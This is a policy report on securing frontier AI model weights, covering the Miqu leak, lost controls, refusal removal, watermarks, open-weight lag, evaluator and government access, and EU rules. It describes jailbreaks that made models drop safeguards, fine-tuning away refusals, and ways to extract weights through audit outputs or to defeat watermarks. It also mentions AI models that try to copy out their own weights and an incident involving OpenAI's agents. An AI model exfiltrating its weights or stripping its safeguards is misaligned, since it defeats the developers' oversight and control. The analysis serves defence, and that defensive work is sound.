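Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and did very well on tests. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He did not say when the customer had received it or under what terms.

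The customer had a compressed, watermarked version. The largest file was 48.8 gigabytes (GB), or about 5.6 bits per parameter, and the smallest was 25.5 GB. Either would fit on a cheap portable drive.

Mistral made no public attempt to remove the files. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the leaker's page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, suggesting that the leaker "might consider attribution". Ten months later the page still offered all three files. Mistral's restraint was probably sensible, because people had already copied the model and a takedown would have annoyed the programmers whose goodwill the company depended on.

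People who had the leaked weights also modified them. In the comments under Mensch's edit, *Might consider attribution*, one user noted that others had converted the compressed weights back to the 16-bit format several times, which makes them easier to train further but doesn't restore the precision lost in compression. Someone else stacked overlapping ranges of the original's layers to build a larger model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, which was still available in August 2026. Removing the original file would not have removed these modified versions.

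The watermark didn't prevent any of this, but it may have helped Mistral work out which customer the file came from, though Mensch didn't say how the company knew.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish treat both leaks as a result of sharing weights with outsiders. If Meta and Mistral had only let partners query the models, the partners would have had no file to leak. Volkov and colleagues think query-only access is too strict as a general rule, because outside auditors who can't examine a model's internals do much shallower work.

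### Both models were weak by today's standards

Neither leaked model was a frontier model. GPT-4 came out less than two weeks after the LLaMA torrent, and it still outperformed the Mistral model on most tests when that model leaked ten months later.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single index of AI ability. The original GPT-4 scores about 126. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026 for anyone to download, scores about 152, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scores about 158. The leaked LLaMA and Mistral models are therefore much worse than what anyone can now get free and legally.

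The two leaks are good evidence of how files spread, but not of how much harm a stolen frontier model could do. They were also public, whereas a spy agency that stole a model would want to keep it from its rivals. The developer might not learn of such a theft for years, if at all.

### The controls that stop working

Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, are the closest thing to a stolen frontier model that outsiders can study. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It concluded that once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, improve safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. A thief with a private, readable copy escapes the same controls.

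| Control | What it depends on | Effect on a readable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the decryption key | The holder still needing the key | None |
| Banning an account | Queries going through the developer's service | None, because the thief needs no account |
| Keeping usage logs | The same | The developer sees no queries |
| Filtering requests and answers | A separate program on the developer's servers | None, unless the thief chooses to run a filter |
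| Releasing a safer version | Replacing the old version everywhere | The old version keeps running |

The loss of logs may be the most serious effect of a leak. In 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It found out because the queries went through its own systems, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban or report.

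Safety updates matter too, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. The security company Mindgard spent about a week getting Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions, using only prompts. It told CBS News that the model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look alarming. Even if Moonshot fixed the weakness in its own service the same day, it couldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded.

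### Why a thief can remove the refusals

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. Because this training changes the weights, the safeguard is copied with them, and a stolen model will at first refuse many of the same requests as the original.

Refusal training offers little protection against a thief, who can train the model further because nothing in the file prevents it. A model learns most of what it knows from enormous amounts of text, while refusal training comes later and uses far less. Refusal training makes the model more likely to decline certain questions, but it doesn't reliably remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Further training can make refusals less likely while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact.

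AISI reports that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily. AISI hardly needed to do this in its own tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Models with their refusals removed are also easy to find. CBS News reported in 2026 that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 under a common term for them. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. These search results probably include many near-duplicates, and nobody has checked that each model works. Still, they suggest that hobbyists now remove refusals routinely, so an intelligence agency could do it easily.

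Removing a model's refusals can't add knowledge that the model never had. If a developer keeps the most dangerous biology out of the training data, a thief has to find that material and train the model on it, which should be much harder than removing refusals. A developer that wants a safeguard to survive theft would do better to focus on filtering the training data, although this would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

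### What still slows a thief down

A large model needs a lot of memory to run. The investor Tunguz puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 AI chips with 80 GB of memory each, and a working system needs more. But one user claimed in *Might consider attribution* to run the leaked Mistral model on a rented server that cost $30 a month, with short queries taking under a minute.

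Needing eighteen chips would stop a hobbyist with one computer but not a criminal group that can rent them by the hour. AISI priced attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, each using 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000. A thief running a private copy would pay more per token than a large company does, because the chips would often be idle, but the sum is still small compared with what a successful break-in can earn.

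Computing power limits the size of an operation much more than it limits a single attack. A thief who wanted to serve millions of customers, or run hundreds of thousands of AI agents on research, would need a data center, which some states have but almost no criminals do.

A thief who takes only the weights also lacks the software around the model. A hosted model may come with tools that let it search the web, run programs and keep track of a long task, and the thief has to replace them. This was easy for LLaMA because Meta had published the code for running it. An unpublished architecture would take longer to reconstruct. But other people's tools work with many models, and AISI thinks its tests understated the open-weight models' abilities only slightly, even though it did little to tune its setup for them. Missing software would probably delay a capable thief by weeks rather than years.

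A stolen copy also becomes outdated. Its holder can train it further, as people did with the leaked Mistral model, but doesn't get the developer's next model. Competitors' models overtake it, and eventually so do models that anyone can download. A thief who stole GPT-4 in March 2023 would have had the best model in the world for about a year, but would have little use for it today.

### Marks that trace a stolen copy

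*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Davis Brown and colleagues, bears on what a watermark like Mistral's can do at best. The paper studies how to shrink stolen weights, and it also tests a forensic watermark that identifies where and when someone took a copy.

The mark is a 128-bit message naming, for example, the data center or server and the exact time. The defender adds extra bits so that a reader can correct a few errors, then spreads the message over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model, nudging each slightly up or down. The size of each nudge is

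nudge = 6σ ÷ √R

where σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million weights, each nudge is only 0.6 percent of the usual spread. Looking at one weight reveals nothing, because a change that small disappears among the ordinary differences between weights. The defender knows which weights to read and in which direction each should have moved. Averaging over all R of them shrinks the random variation to σ ÷ √R, so the mark stands out at six times the noise.

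A thief will probably fine-tune the model, which changes the weights. Brown and colleagues therefore worked out which way ordinary training would push the layer and placed the mark at right angles to that direction, where training should disturb it least. They then fine-tuned a marked model on 1.2 million tokens at several learning rates. Fewer than 3 percent of the bits were wrong, and after error correction they recovered the whole message. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip.

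This defense requires few resources and the result is promising, but the test was easy. It covered only one layer, on the assumption that the others would behave the same way. The fine-tuning used about 1/800 as many tokens as the retraining in the same paper's compression attack, and the experiment didn't check whether the mark survives that attack or a deliberate attempt to remove it. Someone with two copies of a model that carry different marks could subtract one from the other to see where they differ, so a lab that marks every copy separately has to worry about a thief who takes two.

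The developer also needs a copy of the leaked or stolen weights to read the mark. It can download one if a leaker posts the file on Hugging Face, but not if a foreign agency keeps the model on its own network and uses it to write hacking tools.

Even a perfect watermark doesn't stop a thief from running the model at full quality. The lab can use it to find which server to fix, and prosecutors can use it to identify a suspect. It may also deter an employee who knows that the copy is traceable, though the employee who leaked Mistral's model either didn't know about the mark or didn't care. Watermarks are worth a tenth of a second for their help with future thefts, but they shouldn't count as a limit on the damage once a model has been stolen.

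### If free models are only months behind

People disagree about how much the theft of a frontier model would matter, mainly because of open-weight models. Some fear that a theft could erase a country's lead in AI overnight, or give terrorists and criminals the world's most capable system without its safeguards. Others reply that a similar model will be available to download in a few months anyway.

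According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published the most quoted estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models on May 29, 2026. They found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

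Other measurements are mostly longer.

| Who measured it | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many tests, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks on a network | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag in general ability at 4 to 8 months, based on outside data.

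*How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the real lag is closer to eight months. The analysis also has a bias in the other direction, because private testers often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, and these companies may run the models badly and make them look worse than they are.

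A bigger difficulty is that the lag describes only past progress. A lag of four months means that today's open-weight models match the best closed models of four months ago. It doesn't mean that they will match today's best closed models four months from now. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The open-weight models it tested matched closed models from before those jumps, and AISI declined to predict when they would catch up with the newer ones.

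The lag also starts at a model's release, while a thief inside a lab can take a model before then. A rough formula for the thief's head start over everyone else is

head start = months stolen before release + open-weight lag − months needed to get the copy working

If a thief takes a model two months before release and needs one month to set it up, a lag of four months gives the thief a head start of five months, or nine if the true lag is eight months. The most dangerous models can also be released very late or not at all. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

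Finally, distillation may already be shortening the lag. Better defenses against distillation could lengthen it, which would make stealing the weights more valuable.

### Which harms depend on those months

Four months matter a great deal for some kinds of harm and hardly at all for others.

| Harm | What the head start adds |
|---|---|
| Spam and routine fraud | Almost nothing, because free models are already good enough |
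| A cheap rival service | Some months of sales, if the thief has enough chips |
| Attacks on unpatched software | A lot, because defenders need the same months to patch |
| Faster AI research in a rival state | Several months of better tools, and whatever it builds with them |
| Help with biological weapons | Anything from a few months to many years |

Hacking is the clearest case. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools without safeguards. If an attacker steals the weights at the start of that period, it gets the model at about the same time as the defenders. A hospital or bank then has to fix every flaw in its systems, because the attacker needs only one. The attacker may already have the data it wanted by the time an equally good free model appears.

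The theft of one model would probably do limited damage to a national lead. Chinese companies make several of the best open-weight models, so if those models trail the frontier by about four months, an American lab that lost one model to China would lose roughly that much of its lead. The thief would still lack the know-how behind the next model, and the victim's next release would restore part of the lead. But a rival with lasting access to a lab's network could copy each new model as it appeared, reducing its lag to the time the copying took. It could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research and keep those gains after the model was out of date.

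For biological weapons, the harm from a theft depends on whether someone eventually releases an equally capable open-weight model. If someone does, the theft still does harm by bringing the danger forward by months, but the danger would have arrived anyway. If developers or governments decide that such a model is too dangerous to release, the stolen copy may be the only unguarded one for years.

People disagree about which of these will happen. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The filters on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead. Anthropic didn't sign.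 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, CBS News reported.

The companies' letter is about models that developers choose to release, so it isn't evidence that theft is harmless. A developer can test a model before releasing it, leave dangerous material out of its training, and wait until defenders have had time to patch. A thief takes whatever the lab has, including models it decided not to release. The open-weight lag is a reasonable guide to the harm from losing an ordinary commercial model, but it is of little use for models that labs hold back as too dangerous, which a capable thief would most want.

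## Access for governments and outside evaluators: Los Alamos, RUSI and enclave audits

Labs sometimes give outsiders more access than customers get. A government may want its own copy of a model for secret work. Outside evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, may need to look at a model's internals. Either arrangement can be worthwhile, but it adds people and machines that an attacker can compromise.

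### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards carried locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab in New Mexico. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, a reasoning model, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating, who visited the lab in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI had announced the plan, which also involved Microsoft, in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

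Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado, which had moved to a classified network "earlier this year", was running o3. Keating, writing in Vox, dates the move to August and says scientists first used the system for many kinds of research. If so, the weights were on the machine for about three months before it joined the classified network. Keating also writes that the laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet.

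Researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia nuclear laboratories share the Venado supercomputer. They reportedly use the model from their desktops much as the public uses ChatGPT, which is inference-only access. Venado's administrators presumably have insider access, unless extra protection prevents it.

Neither the laboratory's announcement nor Keating's article mentions whether OpenAI encrypted the drives in the briefcases or, if it did, who holds the decryption keys. If the drives were encrypted and the key traveled separately, someone who stole a briefcase could not have read the file. Venado's accelerators are from the same generation as NVIDIA's H100, which supports enclaves, but neither account mentions whether the laboratory uses enclaves.

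They also don't mention whether OpenAI can withdraw the copy. It probably can't do so alone, because it can't send remote commands to a machine on a disconnected network. Any key service would have to run inside the laboratory, where someone could keep it running. Even if the two sides stay on good terms, the copy will eventually have to be removed. Keating reports that supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, and Venado dates from 2024, so its storage will probably need wiping or destroying between 2027 and 2029. OpenAI will then have to take the laboratory's word that this was done or send someone with a security clearance to watch.

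Stealing this copy would do limited harm today. Open-weight models now score higher than even GPT-5, o3's successor, on Epoch AI's index, and a spy who broke into Venado would probably care more about the nuclear research. But the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for AI in 2026, and a government that has received one model may well ask for newer ones.

### A second site or a remote connection

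A second copy can't make a model harder to steal, however well the second site guards it, because the thief can still attack the first. If the chances of a theft at the two sites are *a* and *b*, and they are independent, then

chance of losing the model = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Keeping a copy of the model at a very secure second site adds little to the risk of theft. To use made-up figures, if a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing the model over some period and a nuclear laboratory has a 2 percent chance, the combined chance is 11.8 percent. Los Alamos may well be safer than OpenAI, because it has decades of practice at keeping secrets and OpenAI's own security was reportedly no better than SL3 in late 2026.

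Alternatively, the developer can keep running the model and give the government a connection to it. OpenAI chose something closer to this for the Pentagon in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). The Pentagon uses the models on its classified network, but only through the cloud. OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards, can update the classifiers that check requests, and involves its own security-cleared staff.

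| Question | Copy on the government's machine | Model run by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What does a stolen user login give an attacker? | Answers | Answers |
| What does a compromised government administrator give? | Readable weights, unless an enclave protects them | The government's queries and answers |
| Who can spot misuse? | The government | The developer, if it may see the queries |
| Who can withdraw access? | The government, in practice | The developer |

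A remote connection clearly protects the weights better, but a cloud that serves a classified network probably needs its own servers, which would hold another copy of the weights. Cloud staff and the developer's cleared employees then become targets too.

Governments have reasons to prefer their own copy of a model's weights. The controls that let a developer cut off a thief also let it cut off the Pentagon, and OpenAI announced its agreement days after a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Queries about weapons are also secret, so a government may not want a company's engineers to read them. These reasons seem good enough to justify a copy for nuclear weapons research, but not for office work on less sensitive material. An agency that wants a chatbot to summarize documents should accept remote access.

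### RUSI's map of evaluators' access

Evaluators rarely need to keep a model, but they may need to see more of it than a government's scientists do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies the risks of each kind of access. It was written for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier labs. Google supported the work. The paper covers access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators, and only to models whose weights are private.

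The task force borrowed its three levels of access from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At AL1, an evaluator sends queries, reads the answers and gets basic documentation. AL2 adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and may allow fine-tuning. At AL3, the evaluator gets the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal findings.

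The levels describe how deep the access goes. Hurel and colleagues also classify it by what the evaluator has access to, and rate each kind as low, medium or high risk for several types of attack. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without this access.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risk of model theft | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Getting around safeguards |
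| Model internals, read only | High | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | Tampering; getting around safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts its purpose |
| Settings, such as hidden instructions | Not rated | None |
| Training data | Not rated | Rebuilding the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Accidental exposure |
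| Tools and connected systems | Not rated | Access that outlasts its purpose |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its purpose |

The task force considers the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Its ratings draw on published research, known incidents and the experts' judgment. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

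RUSI's ratings are less useful for assessing theft because its definition of model theft includes distillation. Queries and computing infrastructure therefore both get "medium", although queries only allow someone to imitate the model, while control of a serving machine can yield the model itself. "Medium" makes sense for infrastructure if the evaluator only learns how the servers are set up, but the rating should be "high" if the evaluator can run code on them. Similarly, the "medium" rating for changing the model's internals is reasonable if the evaluator fine-tunes through an interface and never sees the weights, but too low if the evaluator has the weights file.

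According to the task force, stolen credentials and access that continues after it is needed make every other risk worse. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used the access of someone at one of Anthropic's evaluators to reach Claude Mythos Preview.

RUSI recommends technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. It says developers should be responsible for the technical ones and share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators.

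The technical safeguards include enclaves for access to weights, systems that block exports, hardware security keys, and logins that expire automatically. These work even if the evaluator is dishonest, unless someone breaks the technology. Expiring logins are cheap and would fix the common problem of accounts that still work after a project ends.

The procedural safeguards include screening evaluators' staff, logging and reviewing their sessions, and checking that access has ended. RUSI also wants a security assessment of each evaluator before granting access. That seems especially important for small organizations, which may have nobody in charge of security.

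Contracts can require an evaluator to destroy its data and report breaches. They give the evaluator a reason to behave well but do little against an intelligence agency that has broken into the evaluator's network. Meta's license for LLaMA prohibited most of what happened after the leak.

### The trial by Pour Demain and Tinfoil

Enclaves could let an evaluator study a model's internals without receiving the weights. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried this with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave-based computing. Alejandro Tlaie, who worked on the trial, and a Pour Demain colleague had earlier argued for evaluations that go beyond queries (Tlaie and Farrell (2025), *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) is the public account of the trial, but it was published on the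 website of Tinfoil, the seller.

In the design, the evaluator supplies the test prompts and the code to run them, and the lab supplies the weights and the software that runs the model. Both sides agree on the code, and attestation lets each check that the enclave is running it, much as a key service does before releasing a key. The evaluator's code can record the model's internal activity, alter it to see how the answers change, or trace which blocks of weights handle which inputs. Only the results leave the enclave, through controls that restrict and monitor them.

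Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Zhipu, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. It recorded the model's internals with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the slowdown from the enclave at 33 to 38 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use.

The difference comes from how a processor sends instructions to an AI chip. Generating one token takes hundreds of operations. Normally the software records the sequence once, and the processor then sends a single instruction to replay it. A tool that examines each layer has to interrupt the sequence, so the processor must send the operations separately. In an enclave these messages are encrypted, and each extra one adds a delay.

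| How the model ran | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Operations sent separately | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Operations sent separately, with the recording tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These timings seem to come from a second model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM-5.1's slowdowns separately, as 6.7 percent normally and 33.4 percent with the tool. The table also shows that the full audit took almost five times as long as an ordinary run outside an enclave, which the headline figure leaves out. Most of the extra time came from sending the operations separately. An evaluator who runs a few thousand prompts can tolerate the delay, but it would be a much bigger nuisance in a large study that the lab has to finish before a release date.

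The trial shows that existing tools can examine a large model inside an enclave at a bearable speed, but it provides much less evidence about whether a frontier lab would, or should, allow this. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so no secrets were at risk, and McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name any lab that took part. A frontier lab has its own serving software, which may not work with the free tool, and its model may need more machines than one enclave can protect. The account also doesn't describe anyone trying to steal the weights during the trial. An attempted theft would be the most useful next test, because researchers have already fooled NVIDIA's attestation with equipment costing under $1,000.

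### Results can carry the weights out

An enclave that works perfectly can still leak a model through its results. Most of a language model's weights sit in tables that turn one list of numbers into another:

outputs = W × inputs

Suppose an evaluator may take out a full recording of the inputs and outputs of one such table. If each input list has 4,096 numbers, as in one version of LLaMA, then 4,096 sufficiently different examples are enough to solve for every number in W, up to rounding error. Each token supplies one example, so roughly ten pages of text would be enough. A researcher could easily record that much for an honest study of the model's internals.

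Stealing a whole model this way means taking out at least as much data as the weights would fill at the same precision, because the recorded outputs alone contain as many numbers as W does. A cap on outgoing data therefore works against this attack for the same reason it works against copying the file. If an evaluator may take out 10 megabytes per study, removing the 2 terabytes that a trillion 16-bit parameters occupy would take 200,000 studies. Test scores and charts fit easily under that limit, but raw recordings of internal activity mostly don't.

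*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes building such limits into the system. An interface would give evaluators analytical signals instead of raw parameters, and a controlled exit would cap how much they could extract. This seems the right approach, although a cap on volume won't protect secrets that fit in a single sentence, such as the number of layers in a model or the way it divides work among blocks of weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that labs can consider even the size of the weights sensitive.

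The lab also needs to review the evaluator's code, because it could be written to hide weights in the results. But an evaluator may not want to reveal exactly what it is testing for.

### Google's double-blind tests

In August 2026, Google announced a pilot with real private weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in enclaves on Google's own cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators used unpublished prompts and couldn't see the weights, while Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

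OpenMined supplied the software, so it isn't a neutral source either. It reports that Anthropic and the UK institute tried a similar system in 2024, but with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of questions. Google's pilot is a real advance on that test, and it is better evidence than the GLM-5.1 trial that a lab is willing to take part.

The pilot protected the evaluators' questions more than it protected Google's weights. Evaluators who send prompts over the internet don't see the weights either, but the developer can read their prompts and might train its next model to do well on them. In the pilot, the weights stayed on Google's own cloud, where Google already had to guard them. The new risk was to the evaluators, because Google owns the machines and enclaves protect poorly against an owner who opens the server. Google has little reason to cheat this way on a test of a small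 model, but it would have more if the result decided whether it could release its best model.

The pilot also doesn't show that Google would let outsiders examine a model's internals, since the published descriptions cover only prompts and answers.

A lab could also have one model audited and sell another. To address this, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave sign the test results and publish them in a public registry, where users can check that they are using the audited model. The paper's prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves.

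### What deeper access is worth

Evaluators who can only query a model may miss serious faults. Hurel and colleagues point out that evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, may choose them with unconscious bias, and may misread why a model gave an answer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists problems that queries can't reliably detect, including suppressed abilities and dangerous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove.

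A model's dangerous knowledge matters most for judging the harm from a theft. If a model refuses every question about making a virus more contagious, an evaluator with AL1 access can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned not to share it. The difference matters a lot if someone steals the weights, because a thief can train the refusals away. To find out what a thief would get, the evaluator has to fine-tune the model as a thief would, which takes at least AL2 access.

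The added risk of theft depends on how the lab grants that access. In another invented example, a lab has a 10 percent chance of having its model stolen over some period, and five evaluators each have an independent 5 percent chance of a break-in.

| What the five evaluators have | Chance that someone steals a readable copy |
|---|---|
| Queries only, through the lab's interface | About 10% |
| An enclave that fails in one break-in out of ten | About 12% |
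| Their own copies of the weights | About 30% |

With queries only, there is still a 23 percent chance that an attacker gets into at least one evaluator's account, but the attacker gets answers rather than weights. The last row is a strong argument against sending weights to evaluators, even trustworthy ones. The enclave in the middle row looks worth the risk if the tests find faults that queries would miss, although nobody has measured how often an enclave would fail in practice. The calculation also assumes that the break-ins are independent, but a few organizations test models from several labs, so an attacker who compromises one of them might reach more than one company's models.

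Labs can reduce the risk further by matching access to the test. Someone checking whether a chatbot gives out bomb recipes only needs to query it. Fine-tuning through an interface is enough to measure capabilities that a model's refusals hide. Full AL3 access makes sense for the few studies that depend on the weights themselves, and evaluators can do those at the lab, on a machine that stays there.

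Evaluators who work on a company's premises pose a risk because they become insiders. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator who reads safety documents and queries unreleased models adds little danger to the weights. Independence from the company makes an evaluator's findings more credible but doesn't make their laptop harder to hack, so an evaluator whose login can open the systems that hold the weights should face the same two-party approval, outbound limits and monitoring as a staff researcher.

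## What the law requires: the EU code of practice and US rules

Labs chose most of the protections described so far themselves, but governments have begun to add requirements, mostly in general terms. The European Union legally requires developers to secure the most advanced models, and a voluntary code explains how to comply. California and New York require large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. The US government issued a rule on exporting weights in January 2025 and dropped it four months later.

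### A binding duty and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet this duty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed Samwald, Bengio and the other independent experts who led the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

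A developer can refuse to sign the code and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". But regulators can check a signatory against the code's list of measures, while a developer that hasn't signed has to persuade them that its own approach is adequate.

The duty has covered new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Under the Act, it must state the purpose of a request for information and set a deadline, and a company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

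The most revealing information to request about weights would be the names of everyone who can change the rule that releases the decryption key. The code doesn't require developers to report them.

### Ten professionals and a million euros

Under the code, each developer sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state.

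The code's glossary, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes the outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is close to the criminal groups that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The attacker in the SL5 draft has about 100 times as many people and 1,000 times the budget.

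The code doesn't name state hackers, so they are covered only if the developer includes them in a third category, "other expected threat actors". The developer decides who belongs there after considering what its models can do now and are likely to do soon. A developer whose model can break into government networks would struggle to argue that no foreign state wants it. But the developer makes that judgment first, and the regulator can only object afterwards.

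The code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. The code's definition of insider threats covers senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, planted spies, accidental leaks, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights. ASL-3 excludes every employee who can get access to the systems that hold the weights, so a signatory that promised no more than ASL-3 would fall short of the code. The code lets developers introduce measures in stages as models become more capable, but that is a weak defense for a lab's best model.

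The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, the duty to protect a typical model could lapse within months of its release. This exemption makes sense for an ordinary chatbot, since a thief would gain little. It works less well for a model that is average overall but unusually good at hacking, because the code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare.

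### What the code asks for

For each security objective, the code lists a default measure. A developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code's measures can be arranged by whether they apply to key holders, staff or query users, although the code itself doesn't sort people into these groups.

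| Kind of access | Main measures in the code | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Key custody | At least 256-bit encryption in storage and transit; keys on a security chip; background checks on people who may reach the systems that control access | Who may release a key, and how many people must agree |
| Insider access by people | A register of every device and place that stores the weights; alerts about copying to unmanaged devices; access checks at least every six months; background checks | How many people may have access, and whether a second person must approve each use |
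| Insider access by software | Security reviews of every interface to the weights; limits on output; isolation of AI models that run code; enclaves "as appropriate" | The size of the limit, and when an enclave is appropriate |
| Inference-only access | Vetting of users, and filtering of requests and answers, as examples of safety measures | How to prevent distillation, and how quickly to cut off an intruder |

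The register is probably the most useful of these measures, because a lab can't protect a forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop. The code also calls for decrypting weights only into temporary memory, so that no readable copy remains on a disk after the work.

The EU code is less thorough about keys. Its default is to store them on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip attached to a single machine. That protects a key from someone who copies the machine's disk, but not from an administrator who can change the policy for releasing the key. The only safeguard against such an administrator is the lab's background check. A lab that used a key management service like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design might have to justify it as a substitute, even though it could be safer.

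AES-256 provides the required "256-bit security" for the stored file, but delivery of the key may also have to meet that standard. The common 256-bit elliptic curves give only about 128 bits of security, even against ordinary computers, so a strict regulator could object to a lab that relies on them for this step.

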